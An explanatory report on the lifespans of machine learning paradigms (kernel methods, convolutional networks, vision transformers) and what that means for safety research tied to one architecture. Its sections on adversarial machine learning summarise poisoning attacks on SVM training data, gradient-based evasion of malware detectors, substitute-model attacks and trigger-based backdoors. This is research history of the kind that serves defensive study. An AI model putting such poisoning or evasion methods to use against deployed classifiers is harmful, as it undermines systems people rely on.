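# How Long Dominant Machine Learning Paradigms Last, and What That Means for Safety Research Tied to One of Them

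## What a paradigm is here, and how to date one

Machine learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which programs learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules that a person wrote. Since the 1990s the field has changed its main approach several times. Convolutional networks replaced support vector machines in image recognition, and transformers replaced recurrent networks in language. Developers have since changed how they train transformers more than once. AI safety researchers, who study how to prevent AI accidents and misuse, mostly work on whatever approach is current. *Discussion on the machine learning approach to AI safety*, a forum post about a conference session that the researcher Jan Leike helped to run, describes the usual strategy of choosing problems that advanced AI will probably have and that people can already study in today's systems. This strategy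 works only if the results still apply when the systems change, so it matters how long each approach lasts and how much of the safety work remains useful afterwards.

### Models, training and benchmarks

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers in it, called parameters or weights. It takes an input, such as a photograph or a stretch of text, and returns an output, such as a label or a guess at the next word. Training is the procedure that sets the parameters. In its commonest form a computer runs the model on a batch of examples, measures the error as a single number called the loss, and then nudges every parameter in the direction that lowers the loss:

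θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the set of all parameters, L is the loss, and η is a small step size. The gradient, ∇L, lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Training a large model means repeating this step many thousands of times.

A neural network is a model built from layers of simple connected units, and its parameters are mostly the strengths of the connections. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, gives the example of an image network whose first layers may pick out edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The network learns these features during training, without anyone programming them in. "Deep learning" means training networks with many layers. Developers can choose a network's architecture, which is the form of the computation it performs, separately from its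 training method, which is the procedure and signal that set its parameters.

A benchmark is a shared dataset with a fixed task and a scoring rule. The test examples are kept out of training, so the score measures how well a model does on new cases. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) traces the practice to the late 1980s, when David Aha, then a graduate student, put several datasets online for anyone to download. Researchers had long split data into training and test sets, but the idea that everyone should reuse the same datasets as a common yardstick was new. Benchmark results are now the main argument for any new method, and *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) describes beating the best previous score as the "iron rule" of the field.

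### From Kuhn's exemplars to a working definition

The modern use of the word "paradigm" comes from Thomas Kuhn's 1962 book *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn* distinguishes two senses. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including theories, instruments and values. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a particular solution that later researchers imitate, such as Ptolemy's computations of planetary positions. Researchers get new puzzles from the exemplar, along with methods for solving them and a standard for judging the answers.

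Cristianini (2014) applied the narrow sense to AI, using the contents of the field's longest-running conference series as evidence. On this account, members of a community learn from its success stories which questions and answers are appropriate, and a paradigm shifts when one set of stories replaces another. The main case, told at more length in Cristianini's *Shortcuts to Artificial Intelligence* (2019), began in the late 1990s. Researchers in translation and handwriting recognition stopped trying to write down how language or vision works and instead fitted statistical models to large collections of examples. An accurate prediction came to count as success, whether or not anyone could explain it.

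*The Paradigm Shifts in Artificial Intelligence* (Dhar, *Communications of the ACM*, 2024) sorts the history of AI since the mid-1960s into four paradigms by their exemplars. Expert systems used if-then rules that people supplied. Machine learning, in Dhar's narrower use of the term, derived rules or networks from curated data. Deep learning used many-layered networks that take in raw images and sound. The fourth paradigm, which Dhar calls general intelligence, uses networks pre-trained on very broad data and then put to many uses.

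These categories are too broad for questions about safety research. Dhar gives the last two paradigms the same exemplar, the deep neural network, yet a technique for inspecting a convolutional network may fail completely on a transformer. It is more useful to define a paradigm narrowly, as an architecture or training method that most leading work in an area of machine learning takes for granted. Defining it by what researchers take for granted keeps what is useful in Kuhn. People who publish on language models today rarely have to defend choosing a transformer, but those who choose another architecture usually have to defend that choice.

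This is close to what Dotan and Milli (2019), in *Value-laden Disciplinary Shifts in Machine Learning*, call a "model-type". They point out that model-types guide research much as Kuhn's paradigms do, although they are not theories. Researchers committed to deep learning choose problems that might extend it, and when it fails they adjust its settings or blame a shortage of data or computing power. Kuhn's more contested claim, that rival paradigms lack any common measure, is less important here, but a version of it is discussed below as a difficulty with benchmarks.

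This report counts an approach as a paradigm if it was dominant at the time, however briefly. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* (Hernández-Orallo, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2020) suggests reserving "paradigm" for long-term commitments and calling the short-lived ones "dominant trends". That distinction is sensible for mapping a field, but using it to measure lifespans would be circular, because excluding short-lived cases in advance would make paradigms look long-lived.

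### Paradigms inside paradigms

Several paradigms can hold at once, one inside another. The outermost at present is the neural network trained by gradient steps. The transformer, an architecture built on attention, is one paradigm within it. Attention lets the model weigh every earlier position in its input when it processes the current one. Developers train a transformer to predict the next word across a huge body of text, which produces a large language model (LLM), and then train it further. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) rewards the kind of output people preferred when comparing the model's responses. Reinforcement learning for reasoning rewards correct final answers after the model has written out intermediate steps.

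A change at one level can leave the others unchanged. For example, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, most of the best general-purpose models are still transformers, but since January 2025 their gains have come increasingly from the later stages of training and from extra computation when the models are used, whereas earlier gains came largely from bigger models and more data.

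Murmann and Frenken (2006) describe this pattern in industrial technology. In *Toward a systematic framework for research on dominant designs*, they treat complex products as a "nested hierarchy of technology cycles", in which designers rework some parts quickly and leave others unchanged for decades. They argue that components affecting many of a product's functions are very hard to change successfully, because everything that depends on them has to change too. If machine learning behaves the same way, outer levels should outlast inner ones. Dotan and Milli give some support for this, describing how companies built chips and software libraries around deep learning's computations as it spread. A rival to gradient-trained networks could not use much of this hardware and software, while a rival to RLHF could use all of it.

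The nesting is loose, since a training method is not part of any architecture. Developers could keep RLHF and drop the transformer, or the other way round. Safety research can therefore depend heavily on one and very little on the other. A new architecture could break a tool that reads attention patterns, but a new way of collecting human preferences would hardly affect it. A study of how models exploit errors in a learned reward depends on how those preferences are collected and hardly at all on the architecture.

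### Four dates for each paradigm

Asking when a paradigm began and ended invites confusion unless the events stay apart. Each case needs four entries:

- the year of invention, when someone first published the approach in recognisable form;
- the takeover date, the year it began to hold the best results on the main benchmarks of its area;
- the displacement date, the year another approach took that place;
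- continued use, meaning how long people went on working with it afterwards.

The lifespan runs from takeover to displacement. A paradigm that still dominates has only a minimum lifespan so far.

A paradigm can be invented long before it becomes dominant. Researchers had discussed deep neural networks for decades before 2012, but most of the field thought them computationally impractical (Bao, Lu and Li, 2025, *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*). A paradigm can also remain in use after another displaces it. Dhar compares this to Newtonian physics, which people still teach and use although it fails for subatomic particles and for objects near the speed of light.

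Even a famous takeover can be dated in several ways. ImageNet was an annual contest in sorting photographs into 1,000 classes. According to Dotan and Milli, nobody entered a deep learning model in 2010 or 2011. In 2012 a single team did, with a network called AlexNet, and won. By 2014 nearly all the entries were deep learning models. The takeover therefore dates to 2012 if we go by the best score, but to a year or two later if we go by the share of entries. Other contests suggest an earlier date, since Jürgen Schmidhuber's group had already won four computer vision competitions with deep networks between May 2011 and September 2012. Bao and colleagues start their count in 2013 because the AlexNet team didn't present its paper until December 2012.

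Paper counts give an even later date. Bao and colleagues compared the topics at two long-established machine learning conferences, ICML and NeurIPS, with those at ICLR, which deep learning researchers founded in 2013. The topics converged gradually over the following decade. Some of the delay came from the researchers themselves. The study followed 5,359 scientists who had published at the older conferences between 2003 and 2012, and found that those with past success or settled teams changed direction more slowly. Scientists who stayed closer to their earlier work tended to publish more papers, but after the shift those papers tended to be cited less. Ten extra points of similarity to past work, on a scale of 100, went with a drop of roughly two percentile points in citation rank. A paper count therefore reflects authors' habits and incentives as well as the merits of an approach.

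Deployed systems also tend to lag, because a firm with a working product has to weigh the gain from a new approach against the cost of switching. They are the hardest to date, because developers often have commercial reasons to keep the details of their systems private. Yet the deployment date may matter most for safety, since an approach that was overtaken on benchmarks years ago can still misread medical scans. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues argue that the importance of a paradigm's safety issues depends more on how widely people use it than on how many researchers study it.

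The same group found that safety research lags behind AI research as a whole. In an archive of AI documents from 1970 to 2017, work on representing knowledge in explicit symbols peaked in the mid-1980s overall, but in the early 1990s among safety-related papers. Other approaches showed similar gaps of about five years. The estimate is rough because it relies on keyword matching and only about 1,500 safety papers. If it is roughly right, safety researchers have about five years to study a paradigm while it is dominant, assuming it dominates for ten.

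The benchmark date also has a weakness, because the choice of benchmark changes along with the paradigm, as Dotan and Milli point out. In 2010 ImageNet was a "taster" beside the better established PASCAL VOC contest, which had 20 classes and 19,737 images against ImageNet's 1,000 classes and 1,461,406 images. Deep networks do best with a lot of data. Their victory helped persuade the field that huge datasets were the proper test, and they kept winning on it. Which benchmark counts as the main one is therefore partly decided afterwards, by the researchers whose methods won.

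Every way to date a paradigm has flaws, but benchmark dates are still the best option. They are public, exist for most of the paradigms covered here, and usually come early enough that a researcher could have used them to choose a project. Where respected benchmarks give different dates, a range of years reflects the evidence better than a single year.

### What can outlive a change

An architecture-bound agenda is a line of safety research whose methods or results depend on features of one architecture or training method. Jon Gauthier's 2018 essay *Conceptual issues in AI safety* warns that today's technical solutions may be "fatally attached" to today's technology. A change of technology can remove a problem entirely, or leave it in place but make the old solutions irrelevant. The essay's analogy is New York in the 1890s, where manure from more than 100,000 working horses was a public health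 problem. Cars eliminated the manure problem. Collisions remained a problem, but airbags and stop lights owe little to what people did about runaway horses.

Gauthier listed assumptions of machine learning, including gradient-based learning and reinforcement learning, and expected most of the list to be obsolete within decades. Eight years later, both are still central to the leading models. That is too short a time to refute the forecast, but it suggests asking which parts of an agenda depend on which assumptions. A "solution" includes at least three things that can fail separately: the method, the tool, and the specific finding. The problem the agenda names is a fourth layer to check.

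To illustrate the difference, suppose a hospital trains a recurrent network in 2016 to sort referral letters by urgency. The network reads text one word at a time and keeps a running summary as it goes. A safety team examines it. In 2020 the hospital replaces it with a transformer trained on the same letters.

The problem the team had named was that the network rated letters as urgent because of one clinic's letterhead, regardless of the symptoms. The transformer could do the same, since the pattern is in the letters. Their method was to delete the letterhead, run the letter again and compare the two ratings, which works on any model that accepts text. Their tool was a program that plotted the network's running summary after each word. A standard transformer keeps no such summary, so someone has to rebuild the tool around attention or abandon it. Their specific finding was that unit 212 of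 the summary switched on at the clinic's name. The transformer doesn't have that unit, so the finding applies only to the old network, which nobody runs anymore.

The layers need not fail in this order. If the team had reported its finding as a fact about behaviour, that networks trained on letters from a few clinics rely on letterheads, it might well have held for the transformer, though someone would have to check. Problems can also become less serious without disappearing. Hernández-Orallo and colleagues note that understanding a classifier's decisions is a serious challenge when the classifier is a deep network but much less of one when it is a simple decision tree.

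A layer transfers when people use it on systems of the later paradigm, with or without adaptation. A citation in a later paper is weaker evidence of transfer, because researchers often cite work they no longer use.

Kuhn noticed that after a revolution, a science may no longer be able to explain something it could explain before, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls "Kuhn-loss". The hospital was in a similar position in 2020. It had a better model, but could no longer say which part of its network responded to the letterhead, as it could in 2019.

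## Support vector machines and other kernel methods, 1995 to 2012

In the 2000s, sorting photographs or documents by computer usually took two stages. Researchers first wrote a program that turned each item into a list of numbers, called features, such as counts of edges at different angles or of particular words. They then trained a fairly simple classifier on those lists. For much of the decade the favourite classifier was the support vector machine (SVM), which Cortes and Vapnik presented in *Support-Vector Networks* (1995).

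### How a support vector machine works

Each training example is a point x with a label y, either +1 or −1. A linear classifier draws a flat boundary, w·x + b = 0, where w holds one weight per feature, b is an offset, and the dot product w·x multiplies matching entries and adds the results. It labels a new point by the sign of w·x + b. If one boundary separates the two classes, infinitely many usually do. The SVM uses the one with the widest empty strip around it, called the margin.

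The distance from a point to the boundary is |w·x + b| / ‖w‖, where ‖w‖ is the length of w. Multiplying w and b by the same number leaves the boundary where it was, so we can choose the scale at which the nearest points on each side have w·x + b equal to +1 and −1. The strip is then 2/‖w‖ wide, and the widest strip goes with the shortest w:

minimise ½‖w‖² subject to yᵢ(w·xᵢ + b) ≥ 1 for every training point i

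Real data rarely separate this cleanly, so the standard version allows violations and charges a penalty for each. Either way, only some of the training points affect the answer, namely those on the edge of the strip or on the wrong side of that edge. These are the support vectors. The trained classifier computes

f(x) = Σ αᵢyᵢ(xᵢ·x) + b

where the weight αᵢ is zero for every point that isn't a support vector.

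The training points appear only inside dot products, both in this formula and in the training problem. We can therefore replace the dot product with another function k(x, z), called a kernel. According to *Notes on Kernel Methods in Machine Learning* (2025), k must be symmetric, and the matrix of its values for any finite set of points must be positive semidefinite, as it is for ordinary dot products. Any such k equals a dot product in some larger space, k(x, z) = Φ(x)·Φ(z), where Φ maps points into that space.

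A small example has four points on a plane. Class +1 contains (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and class −1 contains (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Each class occupies opposite corners of a square, so no straight line separates them. Now take k(x, z) = (x·z)². Multiplying out gives

(x₁z₁ + x₂z₂)² = x₁²z₁² + 2x₁x₂z₁z₂ + x₂²z₂²

which is the dot product of Φ(x) and Φ(z) when Φ(x) = (x₁², √2·x₁x₂, x₂²). This map sends both points of class +1 to (1, √2, 1) and both points of class −1 to (1, −√2, 1), and a flat plane fits halfway between. Setting all four α to 1/8 and b to 0 solves the training problem, and the sum reduces to f(x) = x₁x₂. That is positive when the two coordinates have the same sign and negative when they differ, as required.

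The computer never has to calculate Φ. With two features this saves almost nothing, but a 28 by 28 pixel image of a handwritten digit has 784 features, and the same kernel corresponds to a space of 307,720 dimensions. Evaluating the kernel still takes one dot product of 784 terms and one squaring. The popular Gaussian kernel, exp(−γ‖x − z‖²), corresponds to a space with infinitely many dimensions. The trick works for any algorithm that uses its data only through dot products, so researchers soon developed kernel versions of many older statistical methods.

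### The attraction of convex training

Training an SVM is a convex problem, so every downhill path on the loss leads to the lowest value. Two laboratories with the same data and settings therefore get the same classifier. A neural network with hidden layers has a non-convex loss with many local minima, and the result depends on the random starting weights, the step size and when training stops. When a network performed badly in the 1990s, it was hard to tell whether the model was wrong or the training had failed.

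SVMs also came with bounds on their error, one of which takes only a few lines to derive. Removing a point that isn't a support vector leaves the boundary unchanged, so the classifier still labels that point correctly. If we train n times on n examples, leaving out a different example each time and testing on it, the number of mistakes can't exceed the number of support vectors. With 1,000 examples and 50 support vectors, the estimated error is at most 5%. This bound doesn't depend on the number of dimensions, so it could justify using a classifier even in an infinite-dimensional space. The argument assumes that future cases come from the same source as the training data.

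In *Kernel Methods in Machine Learning*, Hofmann, Schölkopf and Smola link statisticians' and mathematicians' interest in kernel methods to the methods' "stronger mathematical slant" compared with neural networks. The methods also had a good practical record. An early tutorial by Burges already listed uses in recognising digits, faces and speakers and in sorting texts by topic.

*Between the Booms*, a history column in Communications of the ACM, reports that Bell Labs built a neural network for reading handwritten digits that went into commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996. Cortes and Vapnik worked at the same laboratory. But neural networks needed a lot of data and computing power, and they stayed marginal until the 2010s. Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, who kept working on them, later wrote that the mainstream had "largely forsaken" convolutional networks until 2012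 (quoted in Dotan and Milli).

### Dating the rise and fall

The best long record for language research is a count of the algorithms named in papers. In *Exploring Academic Influence of Algorithms by Co-occurrence Network*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected the algorithms named in 7,397 papers from 1979 to 2020 at ACL, a leading annual conference on language processing. They used hand-annotated names for papers up to 2015, trained a model on those names to find candidates in later papers, and checked the candidates manually. After they merged variants such as "SVM" and "support-vector machines", 1,632 algorithms remained.

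The team then linked two algorithms whenever the same paper mentioned both, and scored each algorithm's position in the resulting network for every year. The four measures were how many other algorithms it appeared with, how often it lay on the shortest route between two others, how close it was to all the rest, and how evenly its influence was balanced among its neighbours.

The SVM first appears in 2000, in work on a single task. By 2004 researchers were using it for parsing, sentiment classification, summarisation and many other tasks, and it ranked first on three of the four measures. Maximum entropy, another statistical classifier, led on three of the four from 2005 to 2007. The SVM then led on all four from 2008 to 2015. In 2016 recurrent networks and word2vec, which represents words as lists of numbers, took the top places, and the SVM's scores dropped sharply.

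Like other paper counts, these rankings probably lag behind changes in the field. Wang and colleagues note that papers kept naming the SVM as a baseline for newer methods to beat. Their data contain an earlier sign of the change. The SVM was still the top-ranked algorithm in 2015, but the three strongest links in that year's network all concerned neural networks and the procedures used to train them. The SVM had last appeared in one of the three strongest links in 2013.

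How long the paradigm lasted also depends on how we define it. The SVM alone held first place for eight consecutive years, or for twelve if we start in 2004 and ignore the interruption. But maximum entropy classifiers, which were already leading in 2001, also rely on convex training and hand-built features. If we define the paradigm as convex classifiers on hand-built features, it lasted about fifteen years in language research.

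The end of SVMs' dominance is easier to date in vision. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014), the organisers' account of the contest, records that the winners in 2010 and 2011 both fed hand-built features to SVMs. Their error rates were 28.2% and 25.8%, with five guesses allowed per image. In 2012 AlexNet reached 16.4%, while the runner-up, which used hand-built features and linear classifiers, had an error rate of 26.2%. Progress with hand-built features had roughly stalled. The vast majority of entries in 2013 used convolutional networks.

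Non-linear kernels were already becoming less common in the main contest. The 2011 winner used linear SVMs, whose only kernel is the dot product. Scale is a likely reason, since a full table of kernel values for a million images has a trillion entries. The team that won the 2011 object localization contest still used an SVM with a non-linear kernel.

By these measures, deep learning displaced kernel methods in 2012 in vision and around 2015 in language. Some of the gap comes from comparing contest scores with mentions in papers, but much of it seems real. Manning (2015), in *Computational Linguistics and Deep Learning*, wrote that deep learning had hit the language conferences with full force that year but had not yet brought the sudden error reductions of 25% or 50% seen in speech and vision. Most of the gains so far had come from word vectors, which place words with similar meanings near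 each other, rather than from deep networks as such. Researchers could feed word vectors into an existing classifier, so they had less reason to abandon their old methods than vision researchers had after AlexNet. Manning thought that dramatic gains might be possible only for signals such as sound and images. Within two years, recurrent networks led the ACL rankings on every measure.

### Giving up convexity

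Training an SVM is a convex problem, so it finds the best boundary for the features the SVM receives. But people designed those features, and there was no theoretical guarantee that they were good. A deep network learns the features along with the boundary, which makes the loss non-convex, so training is not guaranteed to find the best solution.

AlexNet had 60 million parameters and no guarantee that training would find the best values for them, yet it beat its nearest rival by almost ten percentage points. A good solution from a rich family of functions worked better than the exact optimum from a more limited one, at least with over a million labelled images and fast graphics processors to train on. The field quickly gave up the guarantee and has trained its leading models without it ever since. Researchers who wanted to prove things about a trained model could no longer start from knowing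 exactly what problem it solved.

### Spam, malware and the first attacks

The SVM's error bounds assume that future cases resemble the training data, but spammers have a strong incentive to make their messages differ from it. In *Adversarial Classification*, Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) modelled spam filtering as a game. The spammer's score falls with each change to a message and rises if the message gets through. The filter owner's score rises with correct decisions and falls sharply when the filter blocks legitimate mail. They used naive Bayes, a simpler method that adds up the evidence from each word, and left SVMs for future work.

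In one test set of 481 spam messages, the ordinary filter missed 94. When a simulated spammer could add up to 20 words to each message, it missed all 481. A second filter, which worked out how a rational spammer would have disguised each message, missed 93. When the spammer replaced words with synonyms instead, the ordinary filter missed 408 and the second missed 164. These results depend on each side knowing what the other loses by each action, and on the spammer not expecting the filter to adapt. In a version with repeated rounds, the game never reached a stable state. Words that helped the spammer in one round became signs of spam in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and they became useful again.

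*Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of adversarial machine learning by two of its participants, dates the field from this paper. By 2006 other researchers had sorted attacks into those on the training data, now called poisoning, and those on inputs to a finished model, now called evasion.

Security analysis of the SVM itself came late. In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines*, Biggio, Nelson and Laskov (2012) described their work as a first step in analysing attacks on SVM training data. The paper appeared seventeen years after Cortes and Vapnik's, in the same year as AlexNet. That lag is much longer than the roughly five years that Hernández-Orallo and colleagues estimated for safety research in general.

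In "Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines" (2012), Biggio, Nelson and Laskov describe an attack that adds a mislabelled example to the training set and adjusts it to do as much damage as possible. They tested it on SVMs trained on 100 images to tell pairs of handwritten digits apart, such as 7 and 1. In the runs they show, one planted example raised the error rate from 2–5% to 15–20%. A single random labelling mistake did much less harm. Each image carries unusual weight in such a small training set, so the figures don't indicate what one bad example would do to a large system. The attack also assumes that the attacker knows the whole training set. Biggio and his colleagues call this generally unrealistic, but they defend it as a worst-case analysis and point out that a real attacker could collect similar data instead.

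Some researchers hoped that kernels would make detectors harder to evade. In 2013 Nedim Šrndić and Pavel Laskov tested an SVM with a Gaussian kernel as a detector of malicious PDF files. The most aggressive evasion they could think of worked for only 0.025% of the malicious files. They had no proof of the reason, but suspected that the kernel's complicated map hid the important features from an attacker.

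*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first published in 2013), by Biggio, Corona and colleagues including Šrndić and Laskov, showed that this hope was mistaken. An attacker doesn't need to invert the map, because the gradient of the classifier's score already indicates which changes to an input will make it look more harmless. The team used this gradient to search for the most harmless-looking version of a malicious file within a fixed distance of the original, and easily evaded PDF malware detectors. They also considered an attacker who can't see the classifier, but who trains a substitute on similar data and uses it to design the attack. The earlier test had used an attack suited to linear classifiers, so its low success rate reflected a weak attack and was little evidence of the detector's robustness.

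### Which layers survived

Researchers reported in 2014 that tiny changes to an image could fool deep networks too, so the problem survived the shift from SVMs to deep networks. The threat models also survived. Biggio and Roli describe attacks on deep networks by what the attacker wants, knows, and can change, the same headings that they and others had used for SVMs. Backdoors, which make a network misbehave when an input contains a chosen trigger, fit under poisoning without changing the scheme.

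The worst-case view also carried over, since it does not depend on the SVM. Testers who take this view must design an attack for the particular system they are testing, then strengthen it step by step and record how accuracy falls. A classifier that is more accurate than another on ordinary data can be less accurate under attack.

It is less clear whether all of this counts as transfer. Biggio and Roli complain that deep learning researchers rediscovered much of the older work independently. For example, a defence for deep networks called distillation failed against attacks prepared on a substitute model, and the 2013 evasion paper had already included the idea of using a substitute. They are defending their own field's priority, but the publication dates support them. Ideas that stay valid through a change of paradigm can still do little good for a while if the people who need them come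 from a different community and don't know the literature.

The evasion method applied to deep networks with little change, because it needs only a score with a computable gradient and the 2013 paper already covered small neural networks alongside SVMs. The poisoning method was tied more closely to the SVM. Biggio and colleagues calculated how the boundary would move by using equations that hold exactly at the optimum of the training problem. Training a deep network rarely ends at a point where comparable equations are exact and easy to solve, so researchers could keep the aim but needed a new derivation. Dalvi and colleagues' algorithm similarly depended on a filter that adds up its evidence word by word.

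The guarantees that rested on convexity did not carry over to deep networks, which have no unique optimum to reason from and no direct equivalent of the support vector count. Even for SVMs, these guarantees had offered little security. An SVM trained on poisoned data is still the exact optimum for that data, and the attackers used that exactness to predict where the boundary would go.

SVMs remained in use after 2012, often as the last stage on top of a deep network. Biggio and Roli report tests on one such system, the vision software of the humanoid robot iCub, which uses an SVM to recognise 28 objects from features computed by a deep network. Barely visible changes to a picture of a laundry detergent made the system classify it as a cup. Adding a rule to reject inputs unlike anything in the training data helped only against small changes. With larger changes, the network's features for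 the altered picture were indistinguishable from those of a real cup, so adjusting the SVM's boundary could not have separated the two.

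## Convolutional networks for images, 2012 to 2021

AlexNet, a convolutional network, ended the lead of support vector machines in image recognition. Convolutional networks produced the best results in computer vision until about 2021. Two programmes of safety research developed around them. One studied how small changes to an image can make a network misclassify it, and the other tried to work out from a network's weights how it computes its answers.

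### How convolution works

A convolutional layer slides a small grid of weights, called a filter, across the image. At each position it multiplies every weight by the pixel underneath and adds up the products. Take a 3×3 filter for vertical edges, and an image six pixels wide and six high in which every row is dark on the left and bright on the right:

```
filter:   -1  0  1        every row of the image:   0  0  0  9  9  9
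          -1  0  1
          -1  0  1
```

Over the first three columns every pixel is 0, so the sum is 0. One step to the right the filter covers 0, 0, 9 in each of three rows, and the sum is 3 × 9 = 27. The next position also gives 27. At the last position every pixel is 9, so the positive and negative weights cancel and the sum is 0. Each row of the output is therefore 0, 27, 27, 0, which is high only around the edge. If the edge moves one pixel to the right, the output becomes 0, 0, 27, 27. Shifting the input shifts the output by the same amount, a property called translation equivariance.

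Training sets the nine weights, so nobody chooses them by hand. The layer uses the same nine at all 16 positions, which is called weight sharing. A layer with a separate weight connecting each of the 36 pixels to each of the 16 outputs would need 576 weights.

A real layer has many filters, and each produces its own map of where its pattern occurs. The network usually sets negative values to zero and passes the maps to the next layer, whose filters combine them. Each output depends on 3×3 pixels after one layer of 3×3 filters, 5×5 after two, and 7×7 after three, so later layers can respond to larger patterns.

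### What had to wait until 2012

Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton described AlexNet in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*. They give its winning error rate in the 2012 ImageNet contest as 15.3%, against the runner-up's 26.2%. (The figure of 16.4% given earlier is their score without extra training images from outside the contest.)

Most of the ideas were old. Researchers in the 1980s already trained networks by backpropagation, an algorithm that computes how the error depends on each weight. But networks with many layers were very hard to train, and many people concluded that the task was too difficult. In a prologue to the 2017 reprint, Krizhevsky and colleagues say that this conclusion was wrong and that deep networks needed far more labelled data and computation.

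By 2012, researchers had both large sets of labelled images and graphics cards fast enough to train large networks on them. Earlier sets typically held tens of thousands of images, while the ImageNet contest supplied 1.2 million. The AlexNet team trained its network in five to six days on two graphics cards with 3 gigabytes of memory each. Even 1.2 million images were too few for the network's 60 million parameters, so the team added shifted and mirrored copies. They also switched off a random half of the neurons in two layers at each training step, so that no neuron could rely on particular others.

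Convolution was another way to make up for missing data. It builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels are related and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears in an image, so the network doesn't have to learn them from examples. This advantage should shrink as the number of examples grows, and it did shrink eight years later.

### The Vision Transformer and the convolutional reply

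*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, October 2020) introduced the Vision Transformer (ViT), which cuts each image into patches of 16×16 pixels and processes them with a standard transformer as if they were words in a sentence. Almost nothing about images is built into the model, so it has to learn from data even which patches are neighbours.

Whether ViTs or ResNets did better depended on the amount of training data. ResNets were the standard convolutional networks of the time, with shortcut connections that make very deep networks trainable. When the team trained both on ImageNet's 1.3 million images, the ResNets did better. The team then used subsets of JFT, a private Google collection of 303 million labelled images. With 9 million images, a small ViT did much worse than a ResNet that used similar compute, but with 90 million or more it did better.

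The best ViT reached 88.55% accuracy on ImageNet with one guess per image, barely ahead of the best convolutional network at 88.5%. ViTs had a larger advantage in computation, needing roughly a quarter to half as much as ResNets to reach the same performance in a controlled comparison across five datasets.

Convolution lost its place gradually. *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (Smith, Brock and colleagues, 2023) reports that the last purely convolutional network to set an ImageNet record was NFNet, in 2021. In June of that year, *CoAtNet* (2021) reported 90.88% accuracy for a network that mixes convolution with attention, against 90.45% for the largest ViT. The displacement date is therefore 2021, so convolutional networks were dominant for nine years.

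It is unclear how much of the ViT's success came from attention. Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, started from a ResNet that scored 76.1% on ImageNet and changed it step by step to resemble a transformer, without adding attention. Training it as transformers were trained, for longer and with more data augmentation, raised the score to 78.8%. Changes to the layers, including 7×7 filters in place of 3×3, raised it to 81.4%, so about half of the total gain came from the training recipe. That score was already better than that of Swin, a leading vision transformer that used a similar amount of computation. The largest version of the finished design, ConvNeXt, reached 87.8%.

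Swin itself had borrowed from convolution. A plain ViT compares every patch with every other, so doubling the height and width of an image means sixteen times as many comparisons. Swin limits this growth by restricting attention to small windows, which also restores the assumption that nearby pixels are related. Liu and colleagues argue that much of the progress in vision transformers was aimed at "bringing back convolutions".

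Smith and colleagues then tested whether convolution falls behind at very large scale. They trained NFNets on about 4 billion labelled images and compared them with published ViT results:

| Model | Type | ImageNet accuracy | Pre-training cost (thousand TPU-v4 core hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | convolutional | 90.4% | about 110 |
| ViT-g/14 | transformer | 90.2% | about 120 |
| SoViT-400m/14 | transformer | 90.3% | about 130 |
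| ViT-G/14 | transformer | 90.45% | about 280 |

Three of the four researchers had helped design NFNet and had optimised it for this Google chip. It runs less well on others. Even so, the results are hard to reconcile with the common belief that convolutional networks can't compete when data is plentiful. The 2020 comparison had used ResNets, an older design.

If the two architectures perform about equally well, the switch needs another explanation. Smith and colleagues mention a practical advantage of ViTs: developers can use similar components for images, text and other data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues kept their design close to the original transformer so that they could reuse efficient software language researchers had written. These conveniences probably mattered as much as accuracy. If so, an architecture can lose its dominance because of developments in a neighbouring field, even while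 its results are still competitive.

### Replacement or merger?

Transformers have mostly replaced convolutional networks in large general-purpose systems. *HY-Embodied-0.5* (2026), a report on models for robots, calls the vision transformer (ViT) "the fundamental building block" for enabling language models to process images. The model described in *SAM 3* (2025), which outlines any named object in an image or video, also uses a transformer design.

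*A Strong Baseline for Evaluating Vision Encoders in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Yang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) compares 70 vision encoders, the components that turn an image into something a language model can process. ViTs took the top places, and only one encoder, a ConvNeXt, is labelled as convolutional. The comparison is good evidence of what developers build, but weak evidence about what would work, because it included so few alternatives.

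Convolution remains common in smaller and more specialised systems. In *Ultralytics YOLO26*, Jocher, Qiu and colleagues (2026) rely on standard convolutional operations to detect objects in real time, because these run on almost any phone or embedded chip. They call their product family the most widely deployed in industry, though this is a vendor's claim. They also acknowledge that transformer-based detectors have narrowed the accuracy gap.

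Some developers offer both ViTs and ConvNeXts. *DINOv3* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that its developers used to train smaller models of both types. *NeXt2Former-CD* (2026) compared these models at detecting changes between satellite images. A ConvNeXt with 198 million parameters scored 0.85 on overlap with the correct answer, while a ViT with 840 million scored 0.83. *InGuard* (2026) reports a similar choice in a safety tool, an unsafe-content detector for image generators. ConvNeXt beat ViT at every amount of training data tested, scoring about 92% against 85% with the most data.

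Convolutional and transformer designs have also merged. Even a plain ViT begins with a convolution, because it cuts the image into patches and multiplies each by the same weights, which is the same as applying a large filter with no overlap. *What Does the Encoder Actually Decide?* (2026) lists hybrids that alternate convolution and attention as a separate family. Transformers therefore replaced convolutional networks in the largest models, while the two designs merged in much of the rest of the field.

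The ViT may not last as a separate component. *Youtu-VL 2.0* (2026) compares a 443-million-parameter ViT encoder with a simple 32-million-parameter image layer built into the language model. In one set-up, the ViT scored only 1.3 points higher on tests that combine images and text.

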